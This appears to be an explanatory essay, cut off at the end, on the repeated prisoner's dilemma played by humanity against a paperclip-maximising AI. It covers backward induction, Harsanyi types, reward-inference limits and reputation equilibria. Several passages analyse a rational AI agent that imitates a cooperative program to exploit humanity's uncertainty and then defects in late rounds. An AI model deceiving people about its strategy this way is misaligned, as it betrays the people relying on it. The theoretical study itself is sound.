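# Playing a repeated cooperation game against an AI whose utility function is only partly known

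## What does game theory predict when everything about the opponent is known?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice in every round and can react to earlier rounds. The most studied example has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. When one player is an artificial agent, the other may not know exactly what the agent values, or how reliably its program acts on those values. Game theorists began with the opposite case, in which each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other will maximise them, and knows how long the game will last. Their answer for that case is odd enough that people have argued about it since the 1980s.

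Each round of this game, called the stage game, is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners who can confess or keep silent. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the temptation. Two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

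The prisoners are a slightly misleading illustration, because most readers care a little about the other prisoner. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, therefore swapped them for humanity and an agent that wants only paperclips. The two must share a substance that cures a fatal disease and also makes paperclips. The agent feels neither pleasure nor pain, so humanity has no reason to mind its losses, and it does not mind humanity's. A day later Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, posted a sequel in which the two play exactly 100 rounds, for these stakes in each round:

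| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 million lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 million lives, 0 paperclips | 1 million lives, 1 paperclip |

T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in millions of lives for one side and in paperclips for the other. These payoffs are each side's entire utility from a round, and its total utility is the sum over all rounds.

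If there were only one round, humanity should defect. Defecting brings it 3 instead of 2 if the agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the agent defects. Humanity needs to know only its own payoffs to work this out. The result holds whatever the agent wants, and even if it moves at random, as long as humanity's move doesn't affect the agent's. In a repeated game, that can no longer be assumed, because what humanity does now may affect what the agent does next.

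### Strategies for 100 rounds

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. In a two-round game, a player might have to move in five situations (the opening, and after each of the four possible results of round 1), which makes 32 strategies. A three-round game has more than two million. Two simple strategies come up often. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Tit for tat became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments of the repeated game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the early 1980s, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

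A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given opponent strategy, and a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. Some totals for the 100-round game show why tit for tat runs into trouble here:

| Humanity's strategy | Agent's strategy | Humanity's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | 200 | 200 |
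| Cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect | Tit for tat | 201 | 198 |
| Tit for tat | Always defect | 99 | 102 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 100 | 100 |

Against tit for tat, humanity does best to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, when the agent can no longer retaliate. This gains humanity one point. But if the agent expects that defection, cooperating in round 99 can't secure cooperation in round 100, so the agent does best to defect in round 99 too. Humanity can then respond by defecting from round 98 onward. Each time a player moves its first defection earlier in this way, it earns one point more than it otherwise would.

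### Working back from round 100

Backward induction, which means solving a game of known length from its last round to its first, gives the end result of this process directly. In round 100, neither side can punish or reward the other later, so the round is an ordinary one-shot dilemma and both defect, whatever came before. In round 99, both players know this. Neither can change the other's next move, so only the present payoff counts and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and to every earlier round, back to round 1. Each side finishes with 100 instead of the 200 it would have gained from steady cooperation. Humanity forgoes 100 million lives, and the loss would be larger in a longer game.

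No pair of strategies, however clever, leads to cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one did, and consider the last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could gain a point by defecting instead. By also defecting in every later round, that player would get at least 1 each time, which is all they would have got under the original plan. The original plan was therefore not a best response, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

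There are still many equilibria. For example, a strategy could always defect unless the other player cooperated in round 15, in which case it would start cooperating. Against a permanent defector, this strategy does as well as any other can, because the exception is never triggered. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must still be best responses to each other after every possible history, including those the players never expect to see. The only pair of strategies that passes is permanent defection by both players.

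This argument requires the players to know more the further back it goes from the last round. In round 100, humanity needs to know only its own payoffs and that the round is the last. In round 99, it must also know that the agent ranks the outcomes as the table does, acts on that ranking, and has counted the rounds correctly. In round 98, humanity must also know that the agent knows all this about humanity. By round 1, this chain of knowledge about knowledge has 99 links. A chain of any length is usually covered by assuming common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The full premise is that the payoffs, the rationality of both players and the length of the game are all common knowledge.

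People do not play as the argument predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of fixed length, people behave much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. The argument's premise may simply be false of people, but several theorists suspected a more serious problem, that the premise undermines itself.

### The dispute over the argument

Robert Aumann gave the strongest formal defence of backward induction. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players see every earlier move before they make their own. The paperclip game does not quite qualify, since the two sides move simultaneously within a round, so much of the argument has been about the simpler Centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal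 introduced in 1981.

In a short version, Ann moves first. She can stop, which gives her 2 and Bob 1, or she can pass. If she passes, Bob can stop, which gives Ann 1 and him 4, or he can pass. If he passes, Ann makes the last choice. Stopping gives her 4 and Bob 3, while passing gives her 3 and Bob 6, so she would stop. Bob foresees this, so he would stop before her and take 4 rather than 3. Ann foresees that, so she stops at once and takes 2. Both would have had more if they had passed every time.

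Ken Binmore attacked this reasoning in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) and returned to it in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. He pointed out that only Ann's view of what Bob would do if she passed can keep her from passing. But a rational Ann is supposed never to pass, so if she does, Bob has evidence that she is not the player he took her for, and he would be foolish to ignore it when planning his reply. Sugden (1991) found the same problem in the proof. The claim that rationality requires Ann to stop means that she would earn less by passing. But the premises imply that she never passes, so she can't use them to work out what would happen if she did.

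In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (1992), the economist Philip Reny imagined a book called "Theory of Games" that any player could consult for rational advice, and asked whether it could ever recommend something other than backward induction. His *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) presents a game in which the players cannot keep believing in one another's rationality through every possible course of play. He argued that once that belief can lapse, a player may rationally depart from the backward-induction path, even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start.

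Aumann's reply was to do without the word "would". His 1995 theorem had assumed that players would act rationally even at points that nobody expects to reach. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that for the Centipede this is more than one needs. It is enough that the players choose rationally at the points they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start. Take the last point that play could possibly reach. The player who moves just before it knows that the opponent will stop there, and would earn more by stopping first. So play could never have got that far, unless the point in question is the very first move. (The argument about the last act of cooperation, a few paragraphs back, has the same build.)

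Binmore had already explained, in his reply to the 1995 theorem, why this kind of result would not satisfy him. He thought an argument could not show that passing is unwise if it left out Ann's beliefs about what would happen after she passed. If she thinks Bob is likely enough to pass too, passing is the better move.

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, compared Aumann's theorem with a result by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that appears to contradict it. He found that the two results differ because they rest on different readings of "if the player were to reach this point", and he built a model in which both hold, each under its own assumptions. Binmore himself conceded in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can stand if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

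The mathematics is not really in doubt, but critics seem to have the better case when they argue that the theorem offers no guidance to a player deciding whether to cooperate. If humanity cooperates in round 1 of the paperclip game, the agent sees a move that its premises rule out. It might treat the move as a mistake and keep defecting, or it might guess that humanity is playing tit for tat, in which case it would do well to cooperate for a long while. The premises don't settle which interpretation the agent should choose, yet humanity's reason for defecting in round 1 depended on the agent treating cooperation as a mistake and continuing to defect. The assumption looks even stranger late in the game, when each player must still be certain, after 98 rounds of unbroken cooperation, that the other will defect in the next.

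A single missing belief can also break the chain. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) gives an example with the same short Centipede. Ann passes because she expects Bob to pass. She thinks he gives even odds to her passing again at the end, which would make passing worth 4.5 to him on average, against 4 for stopping. Both players are rational, and each believes that the other is, but Ann does not believe that Bob believes she is rational. Bob actually stops, and Ann ends up with 1. Aumann would probably not object to this example, since he called common knowledge of rationality an ideal condition, like an ideal gas in physics.

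### A game with no known end

Backward induction also needs a last round to start from. Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability δ. The algebra is the same if δ is a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's.

Let both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and then P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

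R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold's numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and its denominator is the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once both players have switched to it, neither can do better by switching back alone.

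A continuation probability of 1/2, which gives an average of two rounds, is just enough to sustain cooperation. At 0.99 the average is 100 rounds. Two players who both use grim trigger then expect 200 each, while a player who defects against it from the start expects 3 + 99 = 102. If everything about the players is common knowledge, they can therefore sustain full cooperation in a game that lasts 100 rounds on average, but not in one that lasts exactly 100 rounds.

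A commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to start the induction, even if nobody expects to get near it, as the philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who can work out that they will never do business more than a million million times. If they reason strictly from that limit, they should cheat each other today. With a constant δ, every round, however remote, has some chance of being played, so there is no such limit and the induction cannot start, whatever the game's average length.

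Cooperation is now a possible equilibrium outcome, but so are many others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee an average of at least P per round by always defecting. The folk theorem covers every pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than P and that the players could produce by moving among the four outcomes over time. For each such pair, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields it if δ is close enough to 1.

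This includes some very unequal arrangements. Suppose the agent defects in every third round while humanity always cooperates, and any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection on both sides. Humanity averages 1⅓ per round and the agent 2⅓. Humanity would prefer the 2 it would get from full mutual cooperation, but departing from the pattern would leave it with about 1, so it keeps cooperating. With the payoffs used here, this is an equilibrium when δ is above roughly 0.83. Permanent defection by both sides is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Tit for tat against itself is a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, but in general it fails the stricter test of subgame perfection. After a single accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting and average about 1.5, so the injured player would do better to keep cooperating.

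Humanity can know the agent's payoffs perfectly and know that the agent is rational, yet still not know whether to expect full cooperation, a one-sided bargain or war. To predict the outcome, it would also need to know the agent's strategy, which is not in the payoff table.

### Dagon's reply

Yudkowsky did not accept that humanity and the agent should defect 100 times. Some of his readers argued against that conclusion on the grounds that two agents who reason identically must also make the same moves. Another commenter, Dagon, granted that rational agents would defect 100 times in the problem as stated, or even 100 million times, but denied that anyone could ever face that problem. Dagon wrote that one never knows an opponent's utility function perfectly, or how perfectly it is implemented, and that people do not even know their own.

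Humanity could doubt either the payoff table or the agent's implementation, and both doubts undermine the first step of the backward induction. The table is wrong if the agent cares about something besides its paperclip count, such as keeping faith with a partner that has cooperated so far. It may then prefer mutual cooperation to a successful defection in round 100. Even if the table is right, the program that produces the agent's moves may be imperfect. A program that copies the last move it saw will cooperate in round 100 if humanity cooperated in round 99, even though defecting would get the agent another paperclip. In either case, humanity can no longer be certain that its move in round 99 has no effect on the agent's move in round 100, and the reasoning about every earlier round relies on that certainty.

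Opening with tit for tat also risks far less than it could gain. If the agent defects every time, humanity saves 99 million lives instead of 100 million. When readers discussed the example again in 2012, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, one of them estimated the gain from even shaky cooperation at 70 or 80 million. A small doubt about the agent might therefore be enough to make cooperation the better opening move.

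## What exactly can be unknown about an artificial opponent?

Dagon named two things that humanity might not know about the agent: what it values, and how faithfully its program acts on those values. Humanity also might not know how many rounds ahead the agent looks or what it expects humanity to do. Even a flawless program for getting paperclips depends on both. A change in any one of these four can change the agent's moves, even if the other three stay the same.

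Suppose first that the agent's values differ from those in the table, because it counts a paperclip gained by betraying a cooperator as worth half an ordinary one. A successful defection is then worth 1.5 to it, less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation, so in round 100 it will cooperate if it expects humanity to.

Or suppose the agent values paperclips exactly as the table shows, but its program has a bug. Its designers meant it to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, so they programmed it to defect when its round counter reaches 100. But they started the counter at 0, so it only reaches 99 in the last round. The agent therefore cooperates in every round, against its own interests.

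Even when an agent has the right values and a correct program, its behavior depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose humanity plays tit for tat over 100 rounds and the agent knows this. An agent that considers only the present round defects every time and collects 102 paperclips. An agent that also considers the next round cooperates, because cooperating now and defecting next brings 2 + 3, while defecting twice brings 3 + 1. It repeats this calculation each round and keeps cooperating until round 100, when it defects because there is no next round. It collects 201 paperclips, so looking one round ahead is enough for a best response.

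An agent with perfect foresight still needs a forecast of humanity's moves. It cooperates for 99 rounds if it believes humanity plays tit for tat, but defects from the start if it believes humanity has reasoned backward from round 100. It may also have beliefs about humanity's beliefs. If it thinks humanity has mistaken it for a simple copying program, it has a reason to keep copying for a while.

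### When the opponent is a language model

The implementation of a language model's strategy includes its instructions as well as its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training fixes the weights, but an operator may instruct the model to get as many paperclips as it can or to be a fair partner, and it will play differently in each case.

The model's behavior also depends on its context, which is all the text it is given, including the record of earlier rounds. If the surrounding software keeps only the last 20 rounds, the model cannot play grim trigger, because by round 50 the record no longer includes a defection in round 3. Chance also matters, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. If this gives the agent a 1% chance of defecting in each round,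 it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without defecting.

"The algorithm" has to mean the weights, the instructions, the context and the sampling procedure, because two copies of a model with the same weights can play differently if any of the other three differ. Someone who has the weights may therefore still not know which opponent they are facing.

### Turning ignorance into a lottery

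Humanity's best strategy depends on what it thinks the agent values, on what it thinks the agent thinks humanity values, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi blamed this regress for game theory's slow progress in analyzing games whose players lack information about each other. Harsanyi (1967) found a way to avoid the regress in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*.

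His method combines everything that a player knows and others may not, including the player's payoffs and beliefs, into a single description called the player's type. He then imagined a lottery that draws a type for each player before the first move. Players see only their own type, but everyone knows the odds. This turns a game with partly unknown rules into a game with known rules and one hidden chance event, like a card game in which players can't see each other's hands. Game theorists already knew how to analyze such games. A solution assigns each type a strategy that does as well as possible given the odds and the other players' strategies.

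Harsanyi's own example was two firms competing on price. Neither knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out about its own. For the paperclip game, a list of types might look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Type of agent | Probability | What sets it apart | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reasoner | 85% | Wants paperclips, works back from round 100 and expects humanity to do the same | Always defects |
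| Late defector | 5% | Wants paperclips and is certain that humanity runs a tit-for-tat program | Cooperates for 99 rounds, then defects; if humanity defects first, defects for good |
| Copier | 5% | Has a program that copies humanity's last move | Plays tit for tat |
| Partner | 5% | Counts a paperclip gained by betrayal as half | Cooperates until humanity defects, then defects for good |

Humanity can now calculate the expected payoff of any strategy. Tit for tat earns 99, 198, 200 and 200 against the four types, which averages about 114 at these odds. Permanent defection averages just over 100. But the strict reasoner's row can't be treated as fixed. If that agent also knows the odds, it can see that humanity has a reason to cooperate, and it may do better by pretending to be one of the other types. A full solution has to work out the strict reasoner's moves and humanity's together.

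Humanity can also plan as if the whole table were one opponent that picks a row at random before round 1 and sticks to it. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives the general result that any set of types, weighted by one's beliefs, is equivalent to a single type that randomises. Facing an unknown fixed program therefore calls for the same play as facing a known program that chooses its behaviour at random at the start.

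Dagon remarks that people do not know their own utility functions, and Harsanyi's scheme can represent this too. If no player knows some feature of the payoffs, each player averages over the possibilities.

The shared odds are much harder to accept. Harsanyi assumed that all the players' beliefs come from one probability distribution, which economists call a common prior, and that these beliefs differ only because each player has seen a different part of the lottery's result. The table breaks this rule because its late defector is certain that it faces a tit-for-tat program. Humanity is not such a program, and it gives the late defector a 5% chance of being its opponent. Under a common prior, the lottery must therefore sometimes pair the late defector with an ordinary humanity. The late defector knows the lottery's odds too, so it could be 99% sure that it faces a tit-for-tat program, but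 not certain. A common prior rules out an opponent that is certain of something false about humanity, and an artificial agent with a badly designed model of people might be such an opponent.

Harsanyi defended the common prior assumption by picturing the players as draws from large populations whose make-up everyone knows. That seems reasonable for firms in an established industry but less convincing for a new kind of agent, since nobody has observed a population of such agents and counted the types. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists who let people have personal utilities were so reluctant to let them have personal probabilities. Harsanyi extended his theory to players with inconsistent beliefs, using a version suggested by Selten in which every possible type counts as a separate player. Without a common prior, the players no longer agree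 on a single lottery over types, so they lack a shared starting point for working out what the other side expects.

The list of types must also include the agent's true type, or one close to it. If humanity assigns a type zero probability, no move by the agent can raise that probability.

### Is tit for tat a program or a preference?

The copier fits awkwardly into Harsanyi's scheme because every type in that scheme maximises its expected payoff, while the copier just copies. Harsanyi's general remedy for such cases was to pretend that a strategy the player can't use is available, but with a payoff so terrible that the player would never choose it.

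*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) uses the same trick for tit for tat. In its main model, there is a small chance that one player can only play tit for tat. A footnote describes an alternative in which that player can use any strategy but has payoffs that make tit for tat better than every other strategy, whatever the opponent does. The results still hold, with slightly longer proofs.

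One such utility function gives the agent one point for cooperating in round 1, and one point in each later round if its move matches humanity's previous move. Tit for tat then scores 100 against any opponent, and each departure from it loses a point. The agent with the faulty program can therefore also be described as a perfectly rational agent with an unusual utility function.

These points depend on more than the outcome of a single round, however. If both sides defect in round 60, the agent gets its point if humanity also defected in round 59 and nothing if humanity cooperated. Kreps and colleagues say that such payoffs "cut across stages". No table of single-round payoffs, added up over the game, can have the same effect. In round 100, only a forecast of humanity's move in that round can matter to an agent with such a table, whereas tit for tat depends only on humanity's previous move.

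If a utility function can depend on the whole history of play, any program can be described as maximising one that awards a point for each move the program would have made. Knowing that an agent "has a utility function" in this sense does not help predict what it will do. The distinction between utility and implementation is meaningful only if one restricts what counts as a utility function. The usual restriction is to sums of single-round payoffs, under which tit for tat counts as part of the implementation. This choice is partly a convention, but it matters because Kreps and colleagues reach different conclusions when only the single-round payoffs are uncertain.

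The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, thinks that the usual restriction is confused. He imagines 100 rounds played for money. Each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Someone convinced that the opponent plays tit for tat can make $1,005 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, but only $510 by always defecting, so cooperation is the better choice in round 1. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, defection is the better choice whatever one believes about the other player. Schwarz concludes that if the payoffs are utilities, the rounds are not prisoner's dilemmas, since utility is supposed to reflect everything the player cares about, including the money still to come.

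Part of Schwarz's objection is about terminology, and can be answered by calling the amounts in each round paperclips and lives, and stating separately that each side cares only about its total. Schwarz accepts this for money. His more fundamental objection is that preferences over a sequence of events break down into values for the single events only if they are separable, meaning that the value of one event does not depend on the others. For example, whether someone prefers water or wine usually depends on what else is on the table.

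The paperclip maximiser passes this test about as well as any agent could, because it values a paperclip from round 3 as much as one from round 90. Other agents may not pass. Suppose an agent minds betraying a partner that has cooperated for 99 rounds, but wouldn't mind betraying one that had defected half the time. No single number represents the value of a successful defection in round 100 to that agent. Humanity may then be wrong to assume it is only unsure which numbers belong in the payoff table, since no such table may exist.

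### Same moves, different values

Humanity may not be able to work out the agent's utility function by watching its moves. An agent that wants as few human lives saved as possible, and doesn't care about paperclips, defects in every round, whatever it believes about humanity's strategy. An ordinary paperclip maximiser also defects in every round if it expects humanity to defect. The two agents therefore make identical moves while humanity keeps defecting, even though the paperclip maximiser would cooperate for 99 rounds if it came to believe that humanity was playing tit for tat.

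Varying the circumstances would distinguish those two agents, but not the following pair. One agent has the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a program that picks whatever maximises its total, while the other has the payoffs −3, −2, −1 and 0 and a program that reliably picks whatever *minimises* its total. They make the same moves after every history, and would still do so if someone changed the stakes, even though the second agent's choices are the worst available by its own utility function.

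Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this observation into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what people want by watching them, but the reasoning also applies to people watching a machine. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all its skill and biases. Then they supposed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so further watching can add nothing.

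Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Suppose the agent plays tit for tat. Its reward function might be constant, with the planner simply running the tit for tat program. It might reward the agent at each moment for making the move that tit for tat prescribes, which repeats the redescription by Kreps and colleagues. Or it might penalise those moves most heavily, with a planner that always chooses the move with the lowest reward.

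Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity does not rule out these contrived explanations. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each contrived explanation consists of that description plus a few trivial instructions, so its length is close to the minimum. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner turns any explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the length.

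They also argued that the explanation most people would accept, with its detailed account of human biases, is much more complicated than the contrived ones. This part of their case is weaker, because a long account of someone's biases might still be the shortest way to generate that person's behavior. Even if it is, the problem created by the two minus signs remains.

People nevertheless guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann took this to mean that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hoped that with a few such assumptions, enough data might determine the rest.

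Later work gives that hope some support. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an observer can identify an agent's reward function if the agent is fully rational and the observer can choose its tasks, and the rationality requirement can be relaxed somewhat. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes another approach, in which the observer first learns how the agent plans by watching it on tasks where its goal is already known. One earlier project judged people's driving skill from the safe assumption that they did not want to hit obstacles.

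The most detailed list of assumptions sufficient to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour comes from economics. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) assume that agents maximise their rewards, apart from random shocks to their preferences, and find that behaviour still doesn't determine those rewards. For instance, one can add a bonus to one round and take it back in the next without affecting any choice. But an observer who knows how much the agent weighs the future and what it expects to follow from its actions can infer the rewards if the reward of one action in each situation is also known. Alternatively, the observer can infer the rewards up to a constant by watching the agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences.

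These requirements are modest by the standards of economics and probably good enough for many purposes. They are also assumptions about the planner, the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said would be necessary. An artificial agent's program provides one more source of evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs for a poker player called Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is *below* one half, because this Alice wants Bob to win. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants the money, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest, whereas a neural network's weights have no such names.

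Even an agent known to be competent and rational can be hard to predict in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how each treatment works for its usual patients, but must now choose a treatment for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done, but they imply opposite treatments, so an observer cannot predict which the AI will choose. In other cases, the observer can rule out some choices.

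Round 100 of the paperclip game is also a new situation, because no round follows it. Ninety-nine rounds of mutual cooperation fit the late defector, the copier and the partner equally well. Humanity should expect a defection if it assumes that the agent wants only paperclips and plans competently, but the 99 rounds don't justify that assumption.

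## Why can a small doubt about the opponent's program make cooperation rational?

Suppose humanity has narrowed the agent down to two programs. With probability p the agent plays tit for tat, and otherwise it defects in every round. Neither program plans ahead or cares what humanity believes, so humanity can compare its own strategies with simple arithmetic:

| Humanity's strategy | Total against tit for tat | Total against permanent defection |
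|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy the agent's last move, then defect in round 100 | 201 | 99 |
| Always defect | 102 | 100 |

Compared with permanent defection, the first strategy gains 99 points if the agent plays tit for tat and loses one point if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the agent plays tit for tat, the first strategy is better when 99p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 1/100. At a probability of 5%, it earns about 104 points on average, against about 100 for permanent defection. In a game of N rounds with these payoffs, the threshold is 1/N, because humanity risks only one point while the possible gain grows with the number of rounds.

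Humanity could often do slightly better by defecting in round 1 and watching what the agent does. Tit for tat always opens with cooperation, so one round is enough to identify it. If the agent cooperates, humanity would cooperate in round 2 while tit for tat defects in return, and the two would then cooperate from round 3 to round 99. This strategy earns 200 against tit for tat and 100 against the permanent defector, which beats opening with cooperation whenever p is below 1/2. But it works only if the cooperative program resumes cooperating after a defection. Against grim trigger, humanity ends up with about 100 instead of 201, so it should be fairly sure which cooperative program it might be facing before it tries this.

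### A rational agent that can imitate

A rational paperclip maximiser may do better by imitating tit for tat for a while than by always defecting, and humanity has to take that into account.

In the first model by Kreps and colleagues, humanity gives a small probability to the agent being able to play only tit for tat. Otherwise the agent is rational, cares only about its paperclips and knows about humanity's doubt. The agent has no doubts about humanity. On their payoff scale, mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the paperclip game gives the same scale, with 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. A player's total on this scale is how many more points it earns than it would from permanent mutual defection.

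Kreps and colleagues use the sequential equilibrium as their solution concept. After every possible history, each player's strategy must be the best available given what that player now believes, and players must revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, wherever it applies. The proof establishes facts about all sequential equilibria, and in the last step about the best of them. It does not describe any such equilibrium in full, because play near the end gets very complicated. Below, q is the probability that humanity currently gives to the tit-for-tat type, and n is the number of rounds left, including the present one.

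1. If it becomes common knowledge that the agent is rational, both sides defect from then on and earn 0 for the rest of the game. With no doubt left, nothing stops the backward induction.
2. If humanity defects, a rational agent defects in the next round. Tit for tat would do the same, so an agent that cooperated would reveal that it is rational and earn 0 afterwards. Defecting earns more in the present round and can't lead to anything worse than 0 later.
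3. If humanity cooperated in the previous round, it can expect at least qn − 1 from the rest of the game. It could cooperate until the agent defects and then defect for good. That earns n against tit for tat and loses at most one point against a rational agent.
4. If humanity defected in the previous round, it can expect at least q(n − 1) − 2. Both kinds of agent will now defect, so humanity learns nothing from the agent's move. By cooperating anyway, humanity loses a point and is then in the position of step 3 with one round fewer to go.
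5. A rational agent can expect at least q(n − 1) − 5. It could simply play tit for tat to the end, and humanity's minimum from steps 3 and 4 would still hold. A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 3 points behind its opponent, so the agent's own minimum is at most 3 lower.
6. Suppose humanity has just cooperated. If the agent defects now, it gains at most 2 points, reveals that it is rational and earns 0 afterwards. If it cooperates, it loses at most one point now and can then expect at least q(n − 2) − 5. Cooperating is therefore better when q(n − 2) − 6 is greater than 2, which means when n is greater than 8/q + 2.
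7. Until that point, humanity is in effect playing against tit for tat, so every spell of defection costs it points. Kreps and colleagues added up these costs. With the paperclip payoffs, their formula allows at most 26/q + 6 rounds in which either side defects, however long the game is.
8. In some equilibria, humanity may still defect now and then in the early rounds. Removing such a defection gives another equilibrium that is better for at least one side and worse for neither. If one sets aside the equilibria that allow such an improvement, nobody defects while more than 8/q + 3 rounds remain.

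The argument rests mostly on step 6. An agent that defects early gets a couple of extra paperclips but destroys the doubt that made humanity willing to cooperate. While many rounds remain, that doubt is worth more to the agent than the paperclips. Humanity learns nothing from the agent's cooperation in this phase, since a rational agent and a tit-for-tat agent would both cooperate. If humanity began with a 10% suspicion that the agent was running tit for tat, it still has a 10% suspicion many rounds later. It keeps cooperating because a rational agent has good reason to keep imitating tit for tat.

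When q is 10%, the agent imitates tit for tat as long as more than 82 rounds remain. This threshold doesn't depend on the game's length, so it covers only the first 18 rounds of a 100-round game but the first 918 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Smaller doubts require longer games. When q is 1%, the proof guarantees imitation only while more than 802 rounds remain, and in a 100-round game it guarantees none once q drops below about 8%. Step 7 gives an even weaker guarantee, since at 10% it allows up to 266 rounds with a defection, which doesn't restrict a 100-round game.

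Kreps and colleagues admit that their bounds are loose. In their example, which uses slightly different payoffs, humanity is certain that it faces tit for tat. Step 8 then allows defections in any of the last ten rounds, although humanity would actually defect only in the last one.

### How the cooperation ends

A related model gives a better idea of what the last rounds might look like. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, describe a method for computing an equilibrium when the doubt is on both sides. Each rational player thinks that the other might be committed to grim trigger. If both sides put this at 10% in the 100-round game, the method gives an equilibrium in which rational players are certain to cooperate through round 93. From then on, each of them defects with some probability, chosen so that the other is indifferent between cooperating and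 defecting:

| Round | Chance that the other player is the grim-trigger type, if nobody has defected yet | Chance that a rational player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 10% | 78% |
| 95 | 12.5% | 57% |
| 96 | 20% | 75% |
| 97 | 25% | 50% |
| 98 | 40% | 67% |
| 99 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 80% | 0% |

Cooperation now counts as evidence. A rational player might have defected in round 94, so a player who didn't is a little more likely to be the grim-trigger type. If cooperation lasts until round 100, the suspicion that the opponent is this type has grown from 10% to 80%, and a rational player then defects. Each rational player can expect about 195 points from the whole game, close to the 200 from unbroken cooperation and nearly double the 100 from backward induction.

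This equilibrium suggests that a 10% doubt can support far more cooperation in a 100-round game than the proof by Kreps and colleagues guarantees. It doesn't tighten their bounds, because it is only one equilibrium of a model with doubts on both sides, while their bounds apply to every equilibrium of a different model.

### When both sides know the truth

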